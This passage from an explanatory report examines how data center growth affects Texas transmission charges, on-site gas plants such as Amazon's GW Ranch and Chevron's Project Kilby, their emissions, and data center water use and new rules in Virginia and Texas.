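Taxes might explain the difference. The yearly cost would fall as customers paid off the lines, and the 30-year total would be about $89 billion, reasonably close to The Highlander's figure. NRG (2025) estimated that the new lines would cost a household more than $200 a year. With $4 billion of added cost and no new customers to share it, a household would pay about $183 a year, or $15 a month. That is roughly 11 times what a household would save if Texas counted 12 peaks instead of four.

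### What has happened to Texas bills so far

Data centers probably explain little of the past increase in Texas transmission costs. The statewide rate rose 121%, from $30.95 per kilowatt in 2013 to $68.55 in 2025. Inflation alone would have raised it to $42.89. Part of the increase came long before the current wave of AI data centers and paid for lines that carry wind power from West Texas to the cities. S&P Global estimates that data centers made up less than 3% of ERCOT's peak demand in 2025.

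NRG says the regulated part of a Houston household's bill, which pays for transmission and local wires, rose from 28% to 40% of the total. That share can rise because the wires cost more or because the power costs less, so it does not show how much the whole bill went up.

More recent requests do reflect growth. Oncor, the state's largest wires company, asked for an increase that would have added $7.90 a month to an average household bill. It filed earlier than expected and cited "hyper-growth" in its territory, according to Lloyd Gosselink's *Agency Highlights*. But that growth includes homes and factories as well as data centers. The parties reached a settlement in principle in November 2025, so the final increase may have been smaller.

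Wholesale power prices rose much less than the price of natural gas in 2025, so they show little sign of an effect from data centers either. PJM's monitor reran that grid's capacity auction without data centers, but Texas has no capacity auction to rerun. Measuring their effect on energy prices in Texas would require modeling, hour by hour, which power plants would have run without them.

### When large steady users can lower other people's costs

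Data centers can lower what other customers pay for transmission, because most of the cost of transmission doesn't depend on how much power the lines carry. If the grid has room for the first data center in the earlier example without new lines, the data center's $6.86 million a year helps pay for existing lines, and other customers pay that much less. The second data center contributes $1.37 million, so it also lowers what other customers pay, but by less than if it paid in full.

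The result changes if the grid needs new lines to serve the data center. Under NRG's assumptions, the data center's $6.86 million covers the first-year cost of about $56 million of transmission. If the data center needs more transmission than that, other customers pay the difference. If it cuts its demand to 20 MW at the peaks, its payment covers the first-year cost of only about $11 million of transmission.

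The same calculation works for the state as a whole. Suppose the new lines add $4 billion a year, everyone else's demand stays the same, and Texas gains 20 GW of data centers:

| Situation | Demand that pays for the lines | Yearly transmission cost per household |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 79 GW | $247 |
| New lines, but no data centers | 79 GW | $430 |
| New lines, and data centers cut to 4 GW at the peaks | 83 GW | $409 |
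| New lines, and data centers pay for all 20 GW | 99 GW | $343 |

If Texas would have built all the lines anyway, the data centers would save each household up to $87 a year. If Texas built the lines only for data centers, the data centers would cost each household at least $96 a year, even with them paying for all 20 GW. The actual effect is somewhere in between, because the Permian Basin needs some of the lines for oil and gas. To keep the rate at $68.55, Texas would need about 58 GW of new demand that paid in full, nearly four times the 15.4 GW of large loads that could start connecting by mid-2027.

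Data centers also have to open and stay open long enough to pay for the lines. The proposed 20-year minimum would cover two-thirds of a line's 30-year life. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) lists special rates for large loads among the ways to prevent stranded costs and subsidies between customers. It also describes data centers as relatively insensitive to price, which suggests that Texas could charge them more without driving many away. At $68.55 per kilowatt, a 1 GW data center would pay about $69 million a year for transmission, which is small compared with its construction cost of around $30 billion.

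Households would also lose the benefit if data centers pushed up the price of energy. For a home that uses 1,000 kWh a month, an increase of about 0.7 cents per kWh would cancel the whole $87.

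## Data centers that build their own gas plants

A data center with its own power plant can open without waiting for Dominion or ERCOT to connect it. If it stays off the grid, it also pays nothing toward transmission lines. By November 2026, developers had announced 165 GW of gas plants to supply US data centers, nearly twice ERCOT's record peak demand. Only a small part of that capacity was under construction.

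### Why developers want their own plants

Building a gas plant usually costs more than connecting to the grid. Developers build their own plants mainly to get power sooner, according to BloombergNEF's Musfika Mishi, whose comments to MIT Technology Review appear in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A data center's chips are worth far more than its power supply, and Rhodium Group's *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (2026) notes that every month of delay postpones the return on the chips.

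A rough calculation shows why the extra cost is bearable. A 1 GW data center costs about $30 billion. If that investment earned 10% a year, opening a year late would cost the owner $3 billion. Martos (2026), who manages a database of gas plants at the research group Global Energy Monitor, uses a price of $1,375 per kilowatt for simple-cycle turbines, which do not reuse their waste heat. With 50% spare capacity, the plant would cost:

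1,500,000 kW × $1,375 = $2.06 billion

Excluding fuel costs, the developer would earn that back by opening about eight months sooner. The wait for a grid connection is often much longer.

Some developers intend to stay off the grid permanently, while others want a bridge plant to power the data center until it gets a grid connection. The plant can then close, serve as backup or keep running. BloombergNEF thinks many bridge plants will keep running, because once the owner has paid for the turbines, switching to grid power saves money only if it costs less than the plant's fuel and upkeep. Texas's current transmission charges add another incentive, since a 1 GW data center would avoid about $69 million a year by running its own plant during the four summer peaks.

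### How much is planned, and where

BloombergNEF counted 124 GW of on-site gas in July. Only 56% of it, or about 69 GW, had a target date, and the firm described 50 GW as speculative projects with no timeline. To provide the 48 GW that BloombergNEF's main forecast requires by 2035, developers would have to finish about 70% of the capacity that has a date.

The newer figure of 165 GW comes from the firm's November study, as reported in EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). In March, data centers worldwide had only 2 GW of on-site gas running and about 7.5 GW under construction, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

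Martos counted 189 GW in August, with 16.9 GW of it under construction. Her total is higher partly because she includes any plant built mainly for data centers, even if it isn't behind the customer's meter. More than half of these projects had no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines, so many of them are probably years from opening, if they open at all.

Texas has 77 GW of Martos's total, or 41%. She gives no figure for Virginia. BloombergNEF's data also show more than a third of the projects in Texas. In *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, Day and Chediak (2026) attribute this to the state's oil and gas resources and historically lenient regulation.

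Northern Virginia is a harder place to build a large plant. Land there is scarce, while one of the West Texas sites covers 8,000 acres. Virginia's new electricity tax also applies to power that data centers generate themselves, so the owner of a plant running at a constant 1 GW would pay about $96 million a year in tax. A year's delay would cost much more than that, so land is probably the bigger obstacle.

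Projects elsewhere in PJM could still affect Virginia. In August, Amazon confirmed that it was in talks with the developers of a 4.5 GW gas plant in Homer City, Pennsylvania, according to Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*. On average, PJM counts 78% of a plant's capacity. At that rate, Homer City could cover about half of the shortfall in the July auction, but only if it sold that capacity to the grid instead of reserving it for a data center.

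### GW Ranch

The gas plant at Amazon's GW Ranch, in Pecos County, West Texas, may become the largest ever built in the United States. The energy company Pacifico developed the project, and Amazon confirmed in August that it had acquired the site and would buy the plant's power. GW Ranch will be Amazon's first off-grid data center campus.

The permit lists 35 turbines with a combined maximum output of 7.65 GW, but gives the normal output as 5 GW. About 23 turbines could supply that much, which leaves 12 to cover maintenance, breakdowns and hot weather. An off-grid site needs a lot of spare equipment because it has no other source of power.

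Texas issued the air permit in January 2026. It allows 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, more than any single source in the country now emits. Baddour (2026), in *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects*, reported in August that it was the country's largest air pollution permit this year. Actual emissions will probably be lower, since companies rarely emit as much as their permits allow. Pacifico has also planned up to 750 MW of solar panels and 1.8 GW of batteries. Even at noon, the panels would supply only 15% of a 5 GW demand.

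Satellite images from July 24 show that crews had begun clearing the land. In early August, Amazon filed state construction permits for three data center buildings, with work due to start immediately. Prime Members for Cleaner Amazon, which opposes the project, expects the first gigawatt or so in 2027 and about 5 GW by 2031, according to its campaign page *Stop Amazon's Texas Gas Plant*. The group stresses that Amazon has not yet built most of the plant and could still change course.

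Amazon says the campus will move to grid service when a connection becomes available. But 7.65 GW of turbines is a very large investment for a temporary supply, and the last turbines may not arrive until 2031.

### Project Kilby

About 30 miles to the west, Chevron plans a 2.67 GW gas plant, called Project Kilby, for a Microsoft data center. Chevron (2026) announced the deal in June. Most of the power would come from large GE Vernova turbines and the rest from units made by a Caterpillar subsidiary. Chevron will use gas from the Permian Basin and add equipment that removes smog-forming nitrogen oxides from the exhaust.

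Chevron's Kilby plant will not have a grid connection at first, but Microsoft has agreed to buy its power for 20 years, according to *Chevron inks deal to power Microsoft data center in Texas* (Lee, 2026). Chevron expects to deliver the first power in 2028, so the contract could last until about 2048, whether or not the plant connects to the grid before then.

The signed contract does not guarantee that Chevron will build the Kilby plant. Chevron said in June that it would make its final investment decision by the end of 2026, once it had met other conditions. Day and Chediak wrote in August that Chevron was already building the plant, but early site work does not commit the company to finishing the project.

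### Effects on the public grid

At first, these plants reduce the demand that ERCOT has to meet. GW Ranch alone could use more power than the 4 GW that S&P Global expected all data centers in ERCOT to need in 2026, and ERCOT would not have to find plants or lines for any of it. The governor's pause gives developers another reason to build their own plants, because it covers only sites that want a grid connection.

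The relief could end suddenly. A new data center on the grid normally takes years to reach full demand, but one that has been running on a bridge plant could add several gigawatts of demand at once. This need not be a problem if the plant also connects to the grid and sells power during shortages. It would be much worse if the owner shut the plant and moved all of the demand to the grid.

Suppose GW Ranch kept running its turbines but wanted the grid as backup for all 5 GW. ERCOT would need enough lines and plants to serve a customer that hardly ever used them. Under current rules, GW Ranch could pay almost nothing for transmission as long as its turbines ran during the summer peaks. The PUC has proposed a minimum charge that would fix this. At the 2025 rate, a charge on all 5 GW would be about $343 million a year.

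Off-grid plants also compete for equipment with plants that supply the grid. The three leading turbine makers have backlogs of several years. Plants for data centers make up half of US gas capacity in development and a third of what is under construction. Dominion will have to buy turbines for its Cumberland plant in the same market. Data center developers have partly avoided the backlog by switching to engines, which manufacturers can supply faster. Martos found that planned engine capacity for data centers more than tripled in six months, to 45 GW.

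Fuel is another shared cost. Clean Energy Group (2026) notes concerns that on-site plants will increase competition for natural gas and make it more expensive. Plants on the Texas and PJM grids burn gas too, so a higher gas price would raise wholesale power prices and, in turn, household bills. Nobody has yet measured how large that effect would be. Amazon says its plant "won't raise electricity costs for Texas families," which is fair for the cost of transmission lines but doesn't account for the possible effect on gas prices.

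The grid can also lose power from existing plants. If a 500 MW plant that serves the grid commits 400 MW to a data center next door, other customers have 400 MW less to draw on, even though demand on the grid has not grown. The Texas rules on shared sites mainly address this case, since they let the PUC reject such a deal or change its terms.

Those rules do little about plants that investors never build for the grid. Developers who build for the ERCOT market have to rely on uncertain energy prices, because Texas has no capacity auction. Chevron, by contrast, has a 20-year contract with Microsoft and is aiming for returns in the mid-teens. Developers with a place in the turbine queue have good reason to prefer a customer like Microsoft, so the public supply could fall behind even if the grid keeps all its existing plants.

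BloombergNEF's November study describes an alternative in which data centers get faster access to the grid if they pay for new plants that connect to it. Other customers could then use the plants' spare capacity, and the data centers would need less of their own. The study warns that US rules often let developers meet this condition with more gas, so the arrangement would help reliability more than the climate.

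### Emissions

BloombergNEF estimates that the on-site gas plants announced for US data centers would emit the equivalent of 345 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year if developers built them all. In the same study, it estimates that the increase in emissions would equal 10% of what the US power sector emitted in 2025. These figures look inconsistent at first because the sector emitted about 1,485 million tons that year, according to the federal data that Day and Chediak cite, and 345 million tons would be 23% of that.

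The likeliest explanation is that 345 million tons is everything the plants would emit, while the 10% is how much more that is than if the data centers had used grid power. The study stresses that on-site gas is dirtier than the grid where developers are building it, which fits this reading. The numbers would then be:

Extra emissions: 1,485 × 0.10 = 149 million tons
Emissions if the grid supplied the same power: 345 − 149 = 196 million tons
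On-site compared with grid: 345 ÷ 196 = 1.76

On-site power would thus be about 76% dirtier than grid power. This figure falls within the range that the climate scientist Hausfather (2026) found in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*. He attributes the higher emissions to inefficient equipment and leaks of methane, the main component of natural gas and a strong greenhouse gas. The agreement between the two estimates makes this explanation more convincing. About 46% of off-grid data centers plan to use simple-cycle turbines and about 34% engines, both of which waste more fuel than combined-cycle plants.

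Other published estimates differ widely, mostly because they cover different plants and assume different running hours:

| Source | Plants covered | Emissions per year |
|---|---|---|
| AFP, with data from the research firm Cleanview | 97 GW | Over 200 million tons |
| Day and Chediak | 126 GW | 318 million tons at 60% use, about 530 million at full power |
| BloombergNEF | 165 GW | 345 million tons |
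| Environmental Integrity Project | At least 74 plants | Nearly 662 million tons |

AFP deliberately used very conservative assumptions for its estimate, published in eNCA's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom*. The highest estimate, reported by Clean Energy Group, comes from an environmental watchdog and is probably based on the plants running almost constantly.

All of these totals are based on developers building everything on the list, which they won't do. If they built only the 48 GW in BloombergNEF's forecast, with the same mix of equipment, the plants would emit about 100 million tons a year. That is about 43 million tons more than grid power would emit, a difference equal to 3% of the power sector's 2025 emissions. Texas could account for much of that, since Baddour found that a handful of its largest projects alone would emit more than 100 million tons a year.

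A grid connection may also save less carbon than the 10% figure suggests. That figure seems to be based on the grid's usual mix, about 40% of which comes from nuclear and renewables. But a new data center needs additional power, and utilities may build gas plants to supply it, as Dominion wants to do in Cumberland County. Even then, an efficient combined-cycle plant would burn less gas than the turbines and engines that many developers are buying.

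## Water use by data centers in Northern Virginia and Texas

BloombergNEF's public summary of its forecast contains no water figures, and water use can't be calculated from electricity use alone. Two data centers that use the same amount of electricity can differ more than tenfold in water use, depending on how they are cooled. Estimates of the growth's effect on water supplies therefore come from river managers, water utilities and universities.

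### How data centers use water

Nearly all the electricity that a data center uses turns into heat. Evaporative cooling removes this heat by evaporating water. Each liter evaporated removes about 0.67 kWh of heat, so a site that relied entirely on evaporation would need about 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. In a closed-loop system, the same liquid circulates between the computers and equipment that releases the heat. The system uses very little water if that equipment cools the liquid with fans, which engineers call dry cooling. But some closed loops pass their heat to a cooling tower that evaporates water, so a site with a closed loop doesn't necessarily save water.

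Withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a river, an aquifer or a public system. Consumption is the part that does not return, mostly because it evaporates. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, estimate that US data centers consume about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with 12% for other customers of public water systems. For every 100 gallons a utility delivers, homes and offices return about 88 through the sewers, while a data center returns about 25.

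Suppose a site draws 100 MW on average and consumes one liter per kilowatt-hour:

100,000 kW × 24 hours × 1 liter = 2.4 million liters, or about 630,000 gallons a day

If the site consumed 75% of the water it withdrew, it would have to withdraw about 845,000 gallons. In Northern Virginia, that would be normal only on a very hot day at a site with evaporative cooling. The Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin (ICPRB), a government body that helps utilities manage the river, gives much lower yearly averages in *Data Centers and Water Use in the Potomac River Basin* (2026). The commission compared utilities' water records with estimates of each site's power demand.

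| Rate of use | Gallons per MW per day | Gallons per day for 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest yearly average | 100 | 10,000 |
| Average of all sites in the basin | 800 | 80,000 |
| Highest yearly average | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| Peak day with evaporative cooling | up to 8,500 | up to 850,000 |

At the basin's average rate, a 100 MW site would evaporate about 60,000 gallons a day, less than a tenth of the amount in the example. About 40% of the region's data centers use only air cooling, and many others switch to outside air in winter.

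### The trade between water and electricity

Dry cooling saves water but uses more electricity, especially in hot weather. Han and colleagues cite a large technology company's campuses in Louisiana, where evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand by 25% to 35% during summer peaks. At those rates, a site that draws 100 MW at the summer peak with evaporative cooling would draw 133 to 154 MW with dry cooling.

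The extra power would be needed when demand on the grid is near its peak. At the July 2026 auction price, capacity for an additional 33 MW of peak load in PJM would cost about $3.7 million a year. In Texas, the same 33 MW would add about $2.3 million to a site's yearly transmission charges if the site drew that power during the four summer peaks. So electricity prices in both states encourage data centers to use water on the hottest days, when water utilities have the least to spare.

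Paying for the water system is less of an obstacle. The estimates from Han and colleagues imply that new capacity to supply a million gallons a day (MGD) is worth roughly $10 million to $40 million. A 100 MW site with a peak need of 0.85 MGD would account for $8.5 million to $34 million, at most about 1% of the $3 billion it might cost to build. The time needed to add supply is a bigger obstacle. One Indiana project to add 25 MGD, partly for a data center, will take about six years, and finding a new source and bringing it into service can take 20 years or more.

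### Water used by power plants

A data center with dry cooling can still use a lot of water indirectly through its electricity, because nuclear, coal and many gas plants need water to condense steam. Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors on environmental risks, studied seven states including Virginia and Texas in *Water Behind the Watts* (2026) and found that power generation uses more water than on-site cooling. The University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia* cites an IEA estimate that generation accounts for about two-thirds of the water data centers consume, and on-site cooling for a quarter.

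The electricity for Virginia's data centers took 21 times as much water as Washington, DC, uses in a year, according to the news site ESG Dive's (2026) account of the Ceres report. This comparison is easy to misread, because most of that water can't have evaporated. The Washington region uses about 400 MGD for 6.1 million people, according to a blog summary of an ICPRB talk, Green Risks' *Water Impacts of Data Centers in the Potomac River Basin* (2025). If the city's roughly 700,000 residents use an average share, 21 times their use is about 350 billion gallons a year, or nearly 40 liters for every kilowatt-hour Virginia's data centers used in 2023.

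A nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity. Even if it shed all the rest by evaporating water, it would consume only about 3 liters per kilowatt-hour. The comparison must therefore count water withdrawn, most of which goes back to the river or lake warmer than before. Withdrawals matter because a plant may have to cut its output if the water gets too low or too warm, but the comparison doesn't show that data centers consume 21 cities' worth of water.

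Power plants also use water in different places from the data centers they supply. Virginia imports much of its electricity, so some of the water used to generate it comes from rivers in other states, and using that water doesn't affect the Potomac. Dominion's proposed gas plant in Cumberland County would be on the James River, which Henrico County tries to protect during droughts by restricting its customers' water use. Wind and solar power need almost no water. The same is true of the simple-cycle turbines and engines in many on-site gas plants, because they don't make steam.

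### Measured use in Northern Virginia

Loudoun Water supplies much of the world's largest data center cluster. Besides drinking water, it sells reclaimed water, treated wastewater that customers can use for cooling but not drinking. It built its first reclaimed water pipes in 2010 and now has 20 miles of them. Deliveries to all reclaimed water customers rose from 736 million gallons in 2024 to more than 750 million in 2025, according to Loudoun Water's *Reclaimed Water Program*.

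The best available split between drinking and reclaimed water comes from Green Risks (2026), a blog's notes on another talk. It reports that Loudoun's data centers used 952 million gallons of drinking water and 90% of the county's 697 million gallons of reclaimed water. The notes give the reclaimed amount as a daily figure, but the utility's totals show that it must be yearly. The data centers' combined use was therefore about 1.58 billion gallons a year, or 4.3 MGD, of which 40% was reclaimed. The drinking water figure is plausible, since Broadband Breakfast's *Dateline Ashburn* put the county's data center use at about 900 million gallons in 2023. *Dateline Ashburn* put the total for Northern Virginia at nearly 2 billion gallons, 63% more than in 2019.

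Reclaimed water probably can't meet much of the future growth in demand. Loudoun Water warns that it may refuse new connections because supply and pipe capacity are limited. The plant that produces the water can treat 15 million gallons a day, but customers receive an average of only about 2 million. The limit may therefore come from summer demand and pipe size rather than the yearly amount of wastewater.

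Using reclaimed water for cooling also reduces the flow of the Potomac, because treated wastewater that evaporates at a data center no longer returns to the river. If that water would have entered the river above the region's drinking water intakes, the utilities downstream have less to draw on. Reuse still reduces demand on the drinking water plants, which helps on hot days.

Data centers' water use varies much more than their electricity use. ICPRB estimates that data centers in the Washington area consumed about 4 MGD on average in 2025 and 15 MGD on the peak day, so the average was 27% of the peak. The same ratio for electricity, called the load factor, is about 90% for Dominion's data center customers. Across all users, the region's average water demand is about 67% of its peak of 600 MGD. A utility has to build pumps and treatment plants for the peak, so a data center can need a lot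 of equipment that it hardly uses for most of the year.

The 4 MGD estimate seems about right. Northern Virginia's data centers used nearly 2 billion gallons of water in 2023. If three-quarters of that evaporated, they consumed 4.1 MGD. ICPRB's average rate gives a somewhat lower 3.2 MGD for the 5,400 MW of data centers in the basin.

Data centers account for 1% of the water the Washington area withdraws, but 9% of the water it consumes over a year and up to 12% of what it consumes in summer.

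Data centers in Prince William County also use far more water on peak days than on average, though on a smaller scale. According to Prince William Water, the county had 34 data centers in 2023, and the average building used 13,600 gallons a day but as much as 102,000 on its highest day. Data centers made up 1.4% of the utility's average demand and 6% of its maximum demand.

JLARC's 2024 study found that 83% of Virginia's data centers used no more water than a large office building and that the industry's water use was sustainable. The Data Center Coalition's *Data Centers and Water Use* still cites both findings. The 83% is a share of sites, so the remaining 17% could account for most of the water. If 83 sites used one unit each and the other 17 used 20 each, those 17 would use 80% of the total. The study also describes the data centers of that time. Developers have since planned more than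 100 million square feet of new ones in the region, on top of the 56 million now operating in the Potomac basin. Many of the new ones pack in more computers and may rely more on water.

### Drought on the Potomac

The Potomac provides 75% of the water for the region's three main utilities, and Washington and Arlington County have no other source. Data centers need the most water in summer, when the river is usually at its lowest and people are watering their lawns.

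In 2025, ICPRB studied whether the supply will last until 2050. It expects regional demand, which hardly changed for decades, to grow by 17%. The risk of a shortage during an extreme drought would rise from 1% in 2030 to as much as 5% in 2050, according to E&E News' *Data centers raise water supply risks in DC metro area, report finds*. Data centers are only part of the reason, as ICPRB's director blames changing weather combined with rising demand.

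In the study's middle scenario, data centers in the Washington area would use about 22 million gallons per day (MGD) on average by 2050 and more than 80 MGD on peak days. Those farther up the river would add 5 MGD on average and 17 MGD at peak. If the region's total peak grew by 17%, to about 700 MGD, the data centers in the Washington area would account for about 11% of it.

The projection looks high unless new data centers use more water per megawatt than today's. At the current average rate, data centers would need 28 GW of capacity to use 22 MGD, or about 37 GW if that figure counts only evaporation. Dominion expects 16.6 GW among its own customers by 2046. The cooperatives will add more, but some of it will be outside the Potomac basin. ICPRB based its estimate on PJM's load forecast, so any speculative projects in that forecast inflate the water estimate too. Better cooling technology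 could also bring actual use below the estimate. Even so, a utility that needs many years to build new supply has to start before it knows which projects will be built.

By late May 2026, Virginia's drought was its worst in 20 years, and every locality was under a drought watch or warning, according to the Virginia Department of Environmental Quality's newsletter, *DEQ News* (2026). On June 4, the Washington region's governments declared a drought watch and asked people to save water voluntarily, according to Potomac Local News' *Region Enters Drought Watch With Voluntary Conservation Call* (2026). Two months later, the Potomac was still low enough that utilities started monitoring it for drought, according to WTOP News' *Recent rain in DC region ‘didn’t do much to dent the drought’* (2026).

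Virginia has no special drought rules for data centers. Most localities treat them like any other customer, according to Henrico Citizen's *Amid statewide drought conditions, data centers face same restrictions*. Mandatory restrictions mainly target nonessential uses such as watering lawns and filling pools. They can cut much of a household's summer use, but a data center can comply and keep evaporating water to cool its computers. State rules also limit large users' consumption when rivers are low, but they cover only users that withdraw their own water, and nearly all data centers buy from a utility. ICPRB recommends extending such rules to large utility customers.

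The problem varies by county. Henrico has 11 data centers, but only one is among the county's ten largest water users, which are mostly apartment complexes and hospitals.

Loudoun Water is storing water in old quarries to prepare for droughts, according to its *Data Centers and Impacts of Water Supply*. WTOP News' *New $25M regional study aims to secure backup water supply* (2026) reports that the three regional utilities are also starting a two-year, $25 million study of a backup to the Potomac. Storage suits data centers well because a utility can fill a quarry in winter and draw on it during the few weeks when data centers need the most water. It cannot help much if the Potomac stays low after the stored water runs out.

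### Virginia's new limits on cooling water

Insurance Journal's *Virginia Study on Data Centers Calls for Tighter Water Regulations* (2026) reports that a state study concluded a data center with evaporative cooling would be unlikely to find a reliable, sufficient supply of groundwater anywhere in eastern Virginia. The same would be true of any other business that needed as much water.

Legislators addressed this problem in the state budget they finished in June 2026. The Virginia General Assembly's *Budget Bill* (2026) requires the Department of Environmental Quality to set criteria by July 2027 for "Cooling Water Scarcity Areas", where evaporation could harm other users. Data centers in those areas will have to show that they have minimized their use of any kind of water for cooling. New data centers in the Eastern Virginia Groundwater Management Area must meet the same requirement if they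 apply for an air permit after January 1, 2027. The department also had to produce a plan by October 15, 2026, for converting existing sites there to air cooling, closed loops or recycled water.

An earlier version would have banned evaporative cooling in the scarcity areas. Governor Spanberger's amendment allows it if the data center combines it with another approved method. In News From The States' *Virginia has a new two-year budget* (2026), Senator Danica Roem objected that the new wording sets no specific limit on water use. Senator Richard Stuart argued that a site can't save water by evaporating it. A complete ban would have raised summer electricity demand, which was a reason to allow some flexibility. But the amended rule only requires a company to satisfy the department, so the department will decide how strict it is.

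The groundwater area covers land east of Interstate 95, while Loudoun County and its data centers are to the west. The new limits will therefore apply to the main cluster only if the department decides that the cluster is in a scarcity area. A separate study of groundwater in western Loudoun and neighboring Fauquier County is due by the end of 2026.

### What Virginia utilities must report

Virginia will soon have much better figures on data centers' total water use. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 496* (2026) requires water suppliers to report how much drinking water and how much reclaimed water they deliver each month to data centers with a state air permit. Suppliers without monthly figures can report quarterly ones. Until now, the state has counted this water as industrial use.

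The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the first full year of data will probably arrive in 2028. The Department of Environmental Quality's newsletter gave an earlier start date of July 2026, but the bill's text is more reliable.

The reports won't show the highest use in a single day, which is the most important number. If a group of data centers used 1 MGD on 29 days of a 30-day month and 10 MGD on the other day, its monthly average would be only 1.3 MGD. Some utilities can't provide monthly figures. Henrico, for example, reads its meters over eight weeks, according to WHRO's *New regulations beef up data centers' required water use reporting in Virginia* (2026). Figures for individual sites will also stay secret. A budget amendment proposed in June would have the SCC combine data on electricity demand, water use and backup generators in a yearly report, with the first due on October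 1, 2026.

### The fight over Google's water contract near Roanoke

The Western Virginia Water Authority agreed to supply a planned Google complex in Botetourt County with 2 million gallons of water per day, rising to 8 million if the site expands. The authority spent months trying to keep these amounts secret. It released them shortly before a contempt hearing in a case brought by a local news site, according to The Roanoke Rambler's *Water Authority Releases Google Data Center Records Ahead of Scheduled Contempt Hearing*.

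The full 8 MGD is twice what ICPRB estimates all the data centers in the Washington area consume on an average day. The authority has 69,000 customers in the Roanoke area, so 8 MGD is about 116 gallons a day per customer. Google may need that much only at its summer peak, but the authority has to keep the capacity available all year.

Han and colleagues quote a county record on a Virginia project that is almost certainly this one, since the two amounts match. According to the record, expanding to 8 MGD "will limit the water supply available" in the authority's service area and hold back other development. It would also force the authority to look for a new source decades earlier than planned. The first 2 MGD may cause little trouble, but the other 6 MGD could use up the spare supply needed for the region's future homes and businesses.

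Residents elsewhere in the state can't make the same calculation. Spotsylvania and Stafford counties blacked out the amounts of water in their agreements with data center companies, calling them trade secrets. FXBG Advance's *How Much Water Have Local Governments Promised to Data Center Companies?* describes its author's decision to take both counties to court. Other customers need to know how much water a company has reserved from a public utility to judge whether they will have enough. That total reveals little about the company's technology, though the company has some reason to hide details that show how its cooling works.

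### Texas

Data centers could account for 3% to 9% of all water use in Texas by 2040, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Data Centers Are Growing in Texas, But Big Questions Remain* (2026). The current share is about 0.4%. Both figures include the water that power plants use to supply the data centers, so they can't be compared with ICPRB's 1% for the Washington area, which counts only water used on site.

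Differences in cooling alone could produce a wide range of water use. If data centers in ERCOT used 107 TWh a year, or 22% of the grid's 2025 total, they would draw about 12 GW on average. At the Potomac basin's average rate, they would withdraw about 10 million gallons of water a day. If they consumed one liter per kilowatt-hour, they would evaporate 77 million gallons a day. Texas is hotter than Virginia, so its data centers can use outside air for cooling for less of the year. The estimate of 10 million gallons is therefore probably too low for a similar mix of equipment.

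The amount of water used to power the same number of data centers could vary widely depending on which plants Texas builds. Much of the generating capacity developers have added in recent years is solar, which needs hardly any water. But data centers also run at night, when some of their power has to come from plants that use steam.

The choice of cooling method matters most in dry West Texas, where several of the largest campuses are being built. If Amazon's GW Ranch drew 5 GW and evaporated one liter per kilowatt-hour, it would consume about 32 million gallons a day, eight times as much as all the data centers in the Washington area. At the lowest rate in ICPRB's range, it would withdraw only 0.5 million gallons a day. An off-grid site can use dry cooling without adding to ERCOT's summer peak, but it has to burn more gas to do so.

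Texas has asked data centers for more detail about their water use than Virginia has, including where the water comes from and what cooling technology they use, but answers to Governor Abbott's audit are voluntary. Virginia's law is easier to enforce because it applies to water suppliers, which already have to report to the state.

The audit's question about water sources may be its most useful. ERCOT can send power from West Texas to Dallas, but Han and colleagues note that moving water over long distances is generally not practical, so a surplus near the Gulf Coast doesn't help a town in Pecos County. Even if data centers used only 3% of the state's water, one of them could take most of what a small utility has to spare in August. Another could use the same amount of treated wastewater without reducing anyone's drinking water, and both would count the same in the statewide total.
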